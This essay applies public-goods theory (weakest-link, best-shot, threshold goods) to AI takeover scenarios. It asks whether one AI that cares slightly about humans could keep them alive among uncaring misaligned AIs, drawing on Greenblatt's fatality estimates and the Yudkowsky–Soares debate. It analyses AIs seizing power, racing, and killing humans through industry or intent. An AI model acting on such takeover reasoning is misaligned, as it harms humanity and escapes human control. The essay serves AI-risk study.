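# Whether One Caring AI Is Enough: Human Survival as a Public Good Among Many AI Systems

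## Public goods and the four ways contributions combine

In economics, a public good benefits everyone who values it, whether or not they paid for it, and one party's use of it leaves no less for others. Examples include a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. Most of the theory of public goods concerns who pays for them and why they are so often underfunded. A smaller part concerns how the separate efforts of many contributors combine to produce the good.

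Suppose that ten powerful AI systems share the world. Three of them care a little whether humans live, meaning they would give up some resources to keep humans alive. The other seven give human survival no weight, though they need not be hostile. Whether three caring AIs are enough depends on what human survival requires. One is enough if a single well-supplied refuge can keep humanity going, but three are too few if humans need all ten to leave the atmosphere alone and only the caring ones will.

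Economists developed the rules for combining contributions while writing about dykes, missiles and pollution. Applying these rules to AI systems is an extrapolation, and the numbers used for AI systems here are invented to show how the rules work.

### Why survival is a public good among the AIs that value it

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want humans to survive. If A pays for the farms and electricity that keep humans alive, B gets what it wanted without spending anything. Human survival is non-excludable, because A cannot withhold the benefit from B without letting the humans die, and non-rival, because B's benefit takes nothing away from A. Economists call a good with both properties a public good.

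The nearest published idea is the "moral public good" in *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an article from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Forethought considers such goods entirely non-excludable, because once one exists, everyone who wanted it has what they wanted, without needing to visit or use it. The article is mostly about people, but the reasoning applies to any parties that want the same state of the world for its own sake, as caring AIs would.

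However, how well human survival fits the definition of a public good depends on what exactly an AI wants. An AI that wants humans to exist gets what it wants even if another AI houses them, but one that wants to talk to humans or collect data about them can be excluded by whoever houses them. Whether a good is excludable varies with circumstances in ordinary economics too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the example of radio broadcasts, which used to be a public good because nobody could easily stop other people from tuning in. Human survival is also public only among the AIs that value it, since the seven uncaring systems get nothing from it.

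B in the example is tempted to free-ride, which means giving less than it would alone because others' contributions already provide the good. Forethought's toy case shows how far this can go. A million people each own a galaxy. Each can use it for simulations of themselves or for something that all of them value, but each values the simulations a thousand times as much. Acting separately, they all choose simulations. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million times as much of it at a thousandth of the value, and so be a thousand times better off by their own standards. But each would do better still by using their own galaxy for simulations while the others switched. A weak concern spread over many parties may therefore produce a lot of the shared good or none at all, depending on whether they can hold one another to an agreement.

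A free-rider and an uncaring AI can look identical from outside because both contribute nothing. But if the other contributors stop, a free-rider that wants humans alive and has the resources to help has a reason to step in, while an uncaring AI does not.

### Adding up, the lowest dyke and the best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Write g₁, g₂ and so on up to gₙ for what each of n contributors gives, and G for the amount of the good that results. Then

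G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

and the good is a summation good. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are the standard case, and the one that the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used in an explainer on asteroid defence: one country's cuts are not enough if the others go on polluting. A tonne is a tonne, whoever abates it.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many goods do not work this way. He called the rule that turns separate contributions into a total the "social composition function". Later authors often call it the "aggregation technology".

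His best-known example is an island. As Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells it, the inhabitants of low-lying Anarchia face a rising sea, and each of them can build a dyke. Once the water tops the lowest dyke, the whole island floods. Everyone's protection therefore equals the height of the lowest stretch:

G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

This is a weakest-link good. Other economists have added the examples of a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship, a military front, and a pretty village with one eyesore.

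The opposite rule is the best shot, and missile defence is the usual illustration. Several batteries fire at one incoming warhead. One hit saves the city, and a second hit adds nothing. What counts is the largest contribution:

G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, put asteroid defence and the search for a cure for Ebola in the same class. They also discuss the survival of an animal species, which is closer to human survival than the examples of dykes or missiles. If the species needs all of its habitat across several countries, protection is a weakest-link good, because one negligent country can cause its extinction. Protection is a best-shot good if any one of several areas would be enough to sustain the species, since a single diligent country could then save it. The good is the same in both cases, but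 biology and geography determine which rule applies.

Brooks makes a similar objection to the island example itself. Suppose Anarchia is a square, with one owner holding the western half and another the eastern half, so that each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square. In the standard account, if the eastern owner refuses to build a dyke, the western owner gives up too, because the water will come in from the east. However, the western owner can also build a dyke down the middle of the island. That takes three sides' worth of dyke instead of two. It is wasteful, since a full ring around the west plus a separate coastal dyke in the east takes five sides' worth, whereas a dyke around the whole island takes four. But it keeps the western half dry whatever the neighbour does.

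Brooks meant this as a criticism of the textbook example, and it seems right, because the island is a weakest-link case only if nobody can build inland. Similarly, anyone who holds that a single uncaring AI would doom humans must also hold that no caring AI could build the equivalent of the inland dyke, an enclosed habitat that stays livable when the land outside does not. That is a claim about engineering and cost, and it doesn't follow from the min formula.

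Hirshleifer (1985), a short note also titled *From weakest-link to best-shot*, made a small correction to the original paper's island example. It withdrew a diagram of how two people rank different combinations of their contributions, which had curved lines where the weakest-link rule requires straight ones. Under that rule, effort above the minimum adds nothing. If A's dyke is already lower than B's, A gains nothing when B builds higher, so A is indifferent between all of B's greater heights. On a graph with A's contribution on the horizontal axis, this indifference appears as a vertical line. The correction did not affect the original paper's argument.

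### Goods that need a minimum

Hirshleifer's rules give the amount of a good that is provided, but some goods are all-or-nothing, such as a bridge that must reach the far bank to be of use. The theory of these goods developed separately. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984), a standard reference from game theory, models a group in which each person makes one fixed contribution or none. If enough people contribute, everyone gets the good, and otherwise nobody does. The paper analyses one version in which contributors to a failed effort get their money back and one in which they don't. The version without refunds looks like the closer match for AI systems, because an AI can't recover the energy it spends on a failed rescue.

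Palfrey and Rosenthal count heads, but a minimum can just as well apply to the total. A threshold good, then, exists only if

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ ≥ T

for some required total T, or only if at least k of the n parties contribute.

The four rules can give very different results for the same contributions. Suppose five AI systems contribute 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of whatever humans need, and the threshold is a total of 12.

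| Rule | Result for 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | If the 10 falls to 0 | If the 0 rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 16 | 6 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best shot | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Threshold of 12 | good exists | good does not exist | good exists |

Under the weakest-link rule, the most generous AI could give a thousand units without changing the result, while a single unit from the idle AI would raise it from 0 to 1. Under the best-shot rule, the contributions of 1, 2 and 3 don't matter unless the largest contributor quits, in which case the result falls to 3. Under the threshold rule, saving humans takes both the largest contributor and help from the others, because its 10 units fall short alone and the other four AIs give only 6 in total. If the threshold counted contributors instead of units, this group would meet a requirement of four but not five, however much the four gave.

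A threshold can also be combined with any of the other rules. No humans survive below a certain supply of food, air and space. If that threshold is 5 units, the listed contributions meet it when they are added up (16) or when only the largest counts (10), but not when only the smallest counts (0).

In the world of ten AIs, the seven uncaring ones each contribute zero. Zeros don't change the sum or the maximum, so a hundred more uncaring systems would leave both the same, but a single zero reduces the minimum to zero. This holds only if zero is the worst an AI can do. These models assume that every contribution is zero or more, so they can't directly represent an AI that ruins farmland other systems have set aside. They can still include such damage by counting restraint from it as a contribution, but the results then depend heavily on what one chooses to count.

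The rule affects how contributors behave as well as how their contributions are combined. Free-riding should be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

### Between the pure types

Real cases seldom fit one of the pure rules exactly. A slightly low stretch of dyke might let in some water without flooding the whole island, and a second cure for a disease may help patients whom the first one fails. Economists call a good weaker-link if an extra unit from a small contributor does more than an extra unit from a large one, but the smallest contribution doesn't alone determine the outcome. They call it better-shot if an extra unit from the large contributor does more.

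Hirshleifer's correction contains a simple way to build the weaker-link kind. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, give each rank a weight, and add:

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, it is the weakest link. Weights that fall from the smallest contribution to the largest give the cases in between. For example, with weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16, the contributions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 total 2, which is above the weakest-link value of 0 but far below the ordinary sum of 16.

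A more general formula appears in Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each β is a positive weight that measures how effective a contributor is. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how the contributions combine. With all the weights at 1, setting ρ to 1 gives the plain sum. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, the working paper behind that article, state that the formula approaches the weakest link as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the best shot as ρ rises towards plus infinity. It can approach these limits quickly. For the list 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, the result is 16 when ρ is 1, about 10.7 when ρ is 2, and 10.02 when ρ is 4, where the four smaller contributions hardly matter.

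The marginal effect of contributor i's contribution is βᵢ(gᵢ/G)^(ρ−1). Among equally effective contributors, this effect is larger for those who give more when ρ is above 1 (better-shot) and for those who give less when ρ is below 1 (weaker-link). A footnote in Caparrós and Finus mistakenly reverses these two cases.

How these formulas treat a contribution of zero matters most for the question of a lone uncaring AI, and the treatment differs among them. When ρ is negative, Cornes and Hartley set G to 0 if any contribution is 0. This keeps the function continuous, because G approaches 0 anyway as any one contribution shrinks toward 0. With ρ at −1, the list 0.1, 1, 2, 3, 10 gives about 0.08, and the list 0.01, 1, 2, 3, 10 gives about 0.01. A single zero therefore makes the whole result zero even when ρ is far from minus infinity. When ρ lies between 0 and 1, small contributors still count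 for more at the margin, but a zero takes nothing away from what the others contribute. Under Hirshleifer's falling weights, a zero lowers the result without reducing it to zero.

Two people could agree that human survival is "somewhat like" a weakest-link good and still disagree about whether one uncaring AI is fatal. To resolve this, they would have to say what happens when one contribution is missing altogether, which is a question about the physical world.

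### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., March 2025) considers whether governments should treat AI safety as they treat a stable climate or epidemic control. The report's case for doing so is that a company that makes its systems safer bears the whole cost while everyone benefits, so companies and countries will each be inclined to leave the work to others. The report also borrows the term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever anyone else does. A single caring AI would count as a privileged group if it could keep humans alive unaided and thought the effort worthwhile.

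The report briefly distinguishes three types of aggregation. It classes the joint development of standards for safety assessment as "aggregate efforts", with the regulation of ozone-destroying chemicals as the precedent. It classes basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI as "weakest link", since unsafe development in one place can endanger all the others. Its "single best-shot" category covers breakthroughs that everyone could use once somebody had made them, such as advances in formal verification (the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). The report has no separate threshold type, though its description of aggregate efforts comes close to one when it mentions a sufficiently broad and deep target that only cumulative work can reach.

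The contributors in that report are states, companies and research institutions that supply safety work, not AI systems deciding whether to devote resources to keeping humans alive. This difference matters because a government that neglects AI safety still suffers if an AI causes a catastrophe. It is therefore a free-rider in the strict sense, and other governments can appeal to its interests. An uncaring AI has no such interest to appeal to. It will contribute only if someone offers it something in return or restrains it, or if its own projects happen to leave room for humans.

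Blomquist and colleagues classify each component of AI safety separately rather than assigning AI safety as a whole to one type. Human survival probably needs the same treatment, because contributions to feeding people may combine differently from contributions to keeping the air breathable.

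## Deciding what counts as survival and what counts as a contribution

Applying the four rules to human survival requires defining the good (the G in each formula) and what counts as a contribution to it (each g). Ten thousand people in a sealed shelter and eight billion people in their own homes are both cases of human survival, but they need very different things from AI systems. If an AI builds the shelter while boiling the oceans, whether it has contributed depends on whether we count the harm it does as well as the help.

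### Three outcomes

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks what happens to people if misaligned AIs take over. He calls AIs misaligned if they go egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them. He counts it as a takeover if they seize effectively all power, unless they do so through deals with humans that they largely keep.

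He counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover causes literally every human to die within 300 years of it. Death here includes being changed without informed consent, if the person would consider the change as bad as dying or if it makes them a very different person. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so his numbers are best read as one informed person's guesses.

"Some humans live somewhere" requires only that humans not go extinct. One sealed habitat with power, air and food would achieve it, even if everything outside were dead. "Most people now alive live" is much harder. The AIs would have to get billions of people into shelter before the outside became unlivable, or keep the outside livable. It would also require that no AI kill billions of people while gaining power. "Earth stays habitable" requires the seas, air and sunlight to all stay roughly as they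 are.

None of these three outcomes guarantees the others. An AI could kill nearly everyone with an engineered virus and leave the planet undamaged, or it could house everyone and then boil the oceans. The outcomes also don't imply that humans are in charge. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the same question, treats survival without control of the future as the default outcome.

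Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, complicates all three. Greenblatt doesn't count it as death if the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader thought most people, with their present beliefs, would consider uploading closer to death than to life. Greenblatt answered that his numbers would hardly change if he counted every upload without informed consent as death, because keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources. Counting only people with living bodies as survivors is simpler. Stored scans need almost nothing from the world around them, so a single AI could supply that kind of survival far more easily than the kind most people have in mind.

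### What each outcome would cost

Greenblatt thinks that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industry. They might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Avoiding this would mainly slow them down. Delay matters to an AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get, because distant galaxies are always moving out of reach. But this happens over billions of years, so the AI would lose only a very small share of the reachable universe through a short delay.

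In the comments, Greenblatt described how the AIs could keep the delay short. They would expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters. They would then build them and move people in, pausing expansion wherever the damage outside would otherwise kill those still waiting, and afterward resume expanding. He put the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The loss would probably be well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs will ever reach.

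Sparing Earth itself would mean doing more of the early growth in space. Greenblatt expects this to delay the AIs by less than three years, and probably less than one, which would still lose them only about a billionth of the total. Keeping humans only as uploads might lose them about a trillionth. This figure looks the least reliable, because Greenblatt also wrote that the main loss from uploading is the delay while the AIs round people up and scan them, and that this delay seems comparable to the one for shelters. If so, uploads would not reduce the loss a thousandfold.

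### How Greenblatt reaches 25% and 50%

If a takeover happens, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about 50% of people now alive to die. The 50% is an average over many possible futures, not a prediction that half of humanity will die. He bases both estimates on three causes of death.

Industrial expansion is the largest of these risks. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, because they care or because somebody else would compensate them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. An AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or it might never get around to such a small priority, as people and organisations usually don't. Several AIs might also be in an industrial race that they can't coordinate to slow down. Since 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, he arrives at a chance of about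 70% that a small motivation exists and is enough.

He then adjusts for two other possibilities. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a large motivation (more than a thousandth), which would probably overcome these obstacles, and the AIs might not want to expand quickly. After both adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people at about 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

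The AIs might also actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, perhaps because humans featured heavily in their training. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. Lastly, the takeover itself could kill many people, especially if the AIs are too weak to be sure of winning while most humans are alive. Assuming industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

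The three extinction figures add up to 24%. He estimates that about 35% of people die in the other 75% or so of futures, which adds 26 points and brings expected deaths to roughly 50%.

Slight care could therefore remove at most 15 of those 24 points. Greenblatt says an extremely small motivation is unlikely to make much difference if an AI gains from killing people during a takeover or wants them dead.

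The estimate also depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs care at least a little. A reader who commented on the notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of quantum reality, and 5–10% to present or future dealings with aliens. Changing only the 85% to 15% lowers the chance that a small motivation exists and suffices from about 70% to 12%.

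Greenblatt has become somewhat less optimistic. In a later comment, he gave a 35% chance that AIs care enough about humans, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. He put more hope in trade, including "acausal" trade, in which parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. He thought it 75% likely that trade would give AIs enough reason to spend that much, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome.

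In the same comment he gave a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, and a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. The 25% seems to replace his original 15% for extinction from industrial expansion, since he presents it as a change of view. If so, adding the other two causes would bring his total for extinction to about a third.

If an uncaring AI contributed for payment, its contribution would be as real as a caring AI's and would last as long as the payment did.

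### Provision, restraint and protection

Greenblatt writes mostly about the AIs as a group, but if there are ten AI systems, what each one does matters. An AI can contribute to human survival through provision, restraint or protection. Provision means supplying what humans need to live, such as food, energy and habitat. Restraint means not killing people or destroying what they need. Protection means stopping other AIs from harming humans.

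Provision can take far less energy than restraint. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so providing enough energy to keep everyone's body going would take 800 gigawatts. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, restraint would mean leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth, and they would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

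The Sun gives off roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the gap would mean losing about 170 million gigawatts, or about 200,000 times the 800 gigawatts. Growing food and running shelters would take far more energy than human bodies use, but even a thousand times more would be less than 1% of the sunlight that Earth receives.

Yudkowsky's figure happens to be close to Greenblatt's billionth, but it is a share of one star's light, while Greenblatt's is a share of everything the AIs will ever reach. An AI that expects to own galaxies would lose almost nothing by giving up a single star, so its main loss would be the delay.

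The gap would also take some deliberate engineering. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, explains why. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so a fixed hole in the swarm would soon drift out of line with Earth. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would cook the planet unless the AIs aimed it elsewhere.

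Provision and restraint are separate contributions, and an AI can make one without the other. In Greenblatt's example, an AI boils the oceans but keeps people alive in a shelter, so it provides for them without showing restraint. An AI that moved all its factories to Mercury and ignored Earth would show restraint without providing anything, even if it didn't care about humans.

A single score for each AI would hide these differences. Suppose an AI houses a million people, but its waste heat ruins the farmland that feeds a billion. It may provide more help than any other AI and also do more harm. Subtracting the harm from the help would treat the shelter as compensation for the ruined farmland, but it doesn't compensate anyone outside it.

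Restraint is also awkward to measure, because it consists of things an AI doesn't do. An AI too weak to heat the oceans loses nothing by leaving them alone, while a powerful one gives up output by doing the same. Humans are equally safe from both for now, but the weak AI may stop being harmless as it becomes more powerful.

What humans need from each kind of contribution depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Provision | Restraint | Protection |
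|---|---|---|---|
| Some humans live somewhere | One habitat with power, air and food | AIs leave that habitat alone | Someone guards one site |
| Most people now alive live | Shelter and food for billions, in time | No mass killing, and heavy industry waits until people are safe | Someone stops attacks on people everywhere |
| Earth stays habitable | Little, if people can still feed themselves | Every AI able to ruin the air, seas or sunlight holds back | Someone polices the planet and the space around the Sun |

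Greenblatt's estimates of what an AI would have to give up to keep humans alive cover provision and restraint but not protection. The figures are for AIs that already hold all the power, so the billionth includes nothing for stopping a rival. An AI willing to accept a month's delay for the sake of humans might not be willing to go to war for them.

### Does slight care lead to any spending?

The discussion so far assumes that an AI that cares slightly about humans will give up something for them. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt this. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them for the energy and materials around them, and to prevent them from building a rival superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the gain in resources would be tiny, perhaps one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.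 Even a very weak preference for or against humans would therefore outweigh it.

Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would collectively spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AI preferences to form as messily as human ones, and sees many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilisation that built it.

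Yudkowsky's best-known reply to arguments of this sort is an analogy with Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it; he would have to want to. This is right, but it doesn't answer Christiano, whose argument assumes that the AI does care a little. Yudkowsky says in the same essay that he is answering only people who think AIs will leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System is large.

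A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made an objection that does apply to Christiano and Greenblatt. The commenter argued that caring slightly about something isn't the same as devoting a small share of one's resources to it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just eats peaches, rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. If saving Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI has to compare Earth with a hundred billion stars, and it may well prefer the stars. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the 800 gigawatts, which they think an AI will spare only if it prefers living humans to everything else it could do with that power.

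The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let V be the value that an AI places on human survival, a the value it gets from each star it uses, and c the number of stars that saving humans would cost. An AI that simply adds up value will save them only if

V > a × c

A reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested numbers that fit this formula. Each human death counts as −1 and each star the AI uses for itself counts as +1,000, so this AI would give up as many as 8 million stars to prevent eight billion deaths. By ordinary standards it cares a great deal, but it wouldn't give up a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. If it could reach a billion such galaxies, 8 million stars would be less than a ten-trillionth of the total.

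An AI that sets aside a fixed share s of its resources for human survival will save humans whenever s is larger than the share needed to save them, regardless of the number of galaxies. Greenblatt told the commenter that this is what he means by a small motivation, and that he would call the apple case a slight preference. He accepts that AIs that care only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep humans alive. But he says people aren't like that, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

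The commenter agreed that people often behave this way but thought this was a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. Another reader argued that an advanced mind so insensitive to scale would lose many of its general capabilities. Greenblatt replied that an AI might not value resources in proportion to their amount, and might care about more than how matter ends up arranged.

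If he defines slight care as willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, then slight care is almost by definition enough when saving humanity takes a billionth. The definition leaves uncertain how many AIs would care that much, and his later 35% is his estimate for AIs that do so without getting anything in return. A commenter who had argued against him at length thought that figure high but not crazy. The commenter mainly worried that an AI might care about a vast number of other things as much as it cares about humans, so that humanity's share would be less than the amount needed to save it.

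The commenter with the peaches raised a further problem, about long plans. Suppose that an AI chooses among options at random but favours the ones it values more, so that the probability of choosing option i, which it values at uᵢ, is

P(i) = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + … + e^(uₙ))

If an AI has a 10% chance of choosing to save Earth each time it decides, and it must decide at three separate stages, the chance that it saves Earth falls to 0.1%. This assumes that the AI reconsiders from scratch each time. Once it had built and filled the shelters, it would give up much less by maintaining them than it did by delaying at the start, so later choices should favour humans more than the earliest ones.

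### Would the care be for living, free humans?

An AI that devoted some resources to humans might not use them to keep humans alive and free. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that an AI's preferences would distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to improve them. It could grant every human wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or it could decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Soares adds that an AI might build an optimised imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing the real one. A reader of Greenblatt's notes compared this to satisfying the desire for a pet with a plush toy.

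Greenblatt answers that the relevant motive is respect for what existing intelligent beings actually want. An AI with that motive could find out whether people wanted to be replaced by imitations. Humans have some of this respect, although it is a narrow target among all possible motives. He thinks AIs are reasonably likely to acquire a little of it even if developers do only as much alignment work as is commercially expedient. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

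Some of the bad futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe still contain living humans. In one, an AI governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and in another, it fulfils people's wishes for spite and vengeance along with their better ones. These examples count more against the hope that slight care would lead to a good future than against the hope that some humans would live somewhere. The nematode paradise and the imitation humanity, however, would leave no humans alive.

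What an AI cares about also affects what it contributes. An AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as humans couldn't satisfy that concern by putting people in shelters. It would need to keep much of Earth habitable, and another reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that saving humans would then seem to take far more resources. Two AIs can also care about humans in ways that conflict. If one uses its resources to keep people alive in their own bodies and another wants to upload them all for their own good, both might call themselves caring, but they are not contributing to the same public good.

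## Testing whether one caring AI can provide for humans

Provision is the contribution that a single AI could most easily make alone. Assume for now that no other AI attacks the people it houses, cuts off its supplies or ruins the land they live on. Provision is then a threshold good, meaning that humans live if the AIs together give at least some amount C to keep them alive. One AI is enough if it is willing to give C by itself. Suppose C is 10 units. An AI willing to give 12 can save humans alone, and a second AI's help would add nothing, so provision behaves like a best-shot good. If ten AIs are willing to give 2 each, any five of them together are enough, so the group can lose five members but not six. An AI willing to give 7 would need two of these smaller contributors to join it. Adding more uncaring AIs wouldn't change any of this, as long as the caring ones still had as much to give.

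AIs can easily combine energy and steel, but they may not be able to combine shelters. If five AIs each build a fifth of a sealed habitat to five different designs, the parts won't make a habitat people can live in. The AIs would do better to supply one builder, or to house separate groups of people, each large enough to last. The effect of falling short also depends on the goal. Half a habitat is no use if the goal is for some humans to live somewhere. But if the goal is for most people now alive to survive, lives saved add up as in a summation good once each habitat is large enough to work. Five AIs that can each house a billion people would save five billion, and a sixth would save another billion.

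### What one AI would give up

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the cost of keeping everyone physically alive at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will ever reach. An AI that holds only part of those resources would have to give up a larger share of what it has. If it holds a fraction r of everything and pays the full billionth alone, the share of its own holdings that it gives up is

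b = 10⁻⁹ / r

| The AI's share of all resources | Share of its own holdings it gives up |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1 part in 10⁹ |
| A tenth | 1 part in 10⁸ |
| A thousandth | 1 part in 10⁶ |
| A millionth | 1 part in 1,000 |
| A billionth | Everything |

An AI with a thousandth of all resources could therefore save humans alone if it were willing to give up a millionth of what it had. If ten AIs held equal shares of all resources and contributed equally, each would give up a billionth of its share. If only three of the ten contributed, each would give up about three billionths. For AIs of this size, splitting the contribution makes little difference to whether they have the resources to save humans.

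The table assumes that providing for humans takes a fixed quantity of resources, whereas most of Greenblatt's billionth comes from delay. The two approaches give roughly the same result if an AI with a tenth of the industry takes ten times as long to build the shelters and loses ten times as large a share of its future by waiting. But this assumes that nobody else claims the AI's share of the galaxies while it builds.

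The billionth is also a share of what AIs will eventually have, and they would have far less when humans first needed shelter. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without any new technology. The estimate is based on US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. At that rate, an AI with a thousandth of the world's industry would need ten doublings, or about ten years, to match what all the AIs together could build at the start. Humans can wait that long if the outside remains livable, but not if they need shelter within a year.

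### Land, supplies and a way in

An AI might hold a tenth of all resources and still be unable to house anyone, because its wealth might consist of mines on Mercury or programs running in other AIs' data centres. To provide for humans, it needs a site under its own control, with reliable supplies of power, air and food. It could buy what it lacks, but then the people it houses would also depend on its suppliers, and they could die if a supplier stopped selling, even if nobody attacked them.

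Humans must also be able to reach the provider. This is easiest if only some humans need to survive, because the people already living on a caring AI's land might be enough. Saving most people would be much harder. If ten AIs each ruled an equal share of the world's eight billion people and three of the AIs cared, 2.4 billion people would already live under a caring AI. The other 5.6 billion would have to leave territory ruled by uncaring AIs. Those AIs might have no reason to keep them, but would also have no reason to organise transport or pause their work while people left.

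### When AIs are racing one another

Even an AI with land, supplies and a way in for humans might be unable to provide for them if it is in a race, because keeping humans alive could then take a substantial fraction of any single AI's resources. Greenblatt includes this case in his 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough, but he doesn't estimate it separately.

The same rescue can cost a billionth in one case and a large fraction in the other because of what happens during the delay. An AI without rivals loses only the galaxies that drift out of reach while it builds shelters. An AI with rivals also loses ground to them. If its output doubles every T months and it stops growing for d months, it ends up smaller than it would have been by the fraction

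1 − 2^(−d/T)

At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, an AI that stopped growing for a month would end up about 6% smaller than if it had kept going. At one doubling a month, it would end up half the size. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. At one doubling a week, the AI would end up about 95% smaller.

But a provider doesn't have to stop growing altogether. A fixed number of people need a roughly fixed amount of food and power. Suppose an AI starts with an output of 1, gives humans a constant amount u and reinvests the rest. If its growth is proportional to what it reinvests, its output after t months is

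x(t) = u + (1 − u) × 2^(t/T)

An AI that spends a fraction u of its initial output on humans, and keeps spending that same amount forever, ends up smaller in the long run by the fraction u than if it had spent nothing on them, however fast it grows. If it starts by spending 1%, it ends up only 1% smaller, because the fixed amount becomes a shrinking share of its output.

Giving humans a constant share of output would be far more expensive. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. After ten years it would have grown 64-fold, while a rival that doubled every year would have grown about a thousandfold. Binder therefore expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output, and competing AIs would face the same pressure.

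How much an AI must give up also depends on how many people it shelters. Suppose that shelters for eight billion people would take an AI's entire output for a month. At the same output per person, a habitat for 10,000 would take about three seconds. A small habitat would probably need more per person, but even at a thousand times as much it would take less than an hour. If output doubles every week, stopping for an hour would reduce the AI's future by about 0.4%. An AI willing to give up 1% of its future for humans would therefore build the habitat even in a very fast race, but one willing to give up only a billionth would not. A race makes it much harder to save most people, and it can keep an AI that cares only slightly from providing even a small refuge.

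An AI can postpone some goals until its race with other AIs is over. For example, if it wanted the universe to contain many happy people, it could grow as fast as its rivals and create those people later, with almost no loss. But an AI that wants people alive today to survive can't wait to save them if industry is already making Earth unlivable, unless it is content to store scans of their brains.

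The AIs could also agree to pause for the same month. None would then lose ground to the others, and each would again lose only about a billionth. But uncaring AIs would have to join the pause, so a single caring AI couldn't bring it about just by being willing to accept its own share of the loss. Without an agreement, a provider may risk more than the percentages above, which are based on the assumption that an AI that falls 6% behind loses only 6%. It could lose everything if the leader were able to conquer the rest.

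### How many caring AIs make a critical mass

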